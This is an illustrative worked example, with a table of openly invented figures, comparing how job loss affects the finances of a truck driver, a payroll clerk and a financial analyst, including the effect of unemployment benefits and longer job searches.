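Suppose a truck driver, a payroll clerk and a financial analyst lose their jobs on the same day. The driver earned close to the national median, and his pay cut is similar to the difference in pay between driving heavy trucks and driving delivery vans. The analyst takes the pay cut that Braga found for graduates. The other figures are invented.

| | Driver | Clerk | Analyst |
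|---|---|---|---|
| Old salary | $60,000 | $45,000 | $110,000 |
| Savings | $10,000 | $6,000 | $80,000 |
| Months out of work | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New salary | $48,000 | $40,500 | $88,000 |
| Essential spending a month | $3,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 |
| Earnings lost over five years | $76,000 | $49,500 | $154,000 |
| Loss as a share of five years' old pay | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| Loss compared with savings | 7.6 times | 8.3 times | 1.9 times |
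| Savings left when the new job starts | −$4,000 | −$18,000 | $47,000 |

The driver loses $20,000 during his four months without work and another $56,000 over the next 56 months because his new job pays $1,000 a month less. The same calculation gives the losses for the other two. It excludes unemployment benefits, taxes, a partner's income and any pay rises the three workers would have had in their old jobs.

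The analyst loses the most money and the largest share of pay, but can cover the family's bills throughout. The clerk loses the least by both measures but is in the most trouble, with $18,000 of debt before the first new pay cheque. The driver is $4,000 in debt and afterwards has a larger pay cut than the clerk.

Unemployment benefits could change this quickly. If the clerk received $1,500 a month for six months, she would owe $9,000 instead of $18,000. A driver who received the same monthly amount for four months would have $2,000 in savings instead of $4,000 of debt.

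The result also depends on whether the three can find work as quickly as people do after an ordinary layoff. If AI were shrinking the analyst's whole profession and her search took 18 months, she would lose $242,000 over five years, or 44% of her old pay. Her savings would run out in the fifteenth month, and she would owe $19,000, about as much as the clerk, by the time she found a job.

The worst case for the driver may be never working again. If he is 60, had planned to work until 65 and leaves the labour force, as some displaced transport workers have, he loses all $300,000 of the pay he was expecting. He would also have to live on his savings and any pension for five years longer than he had planned.
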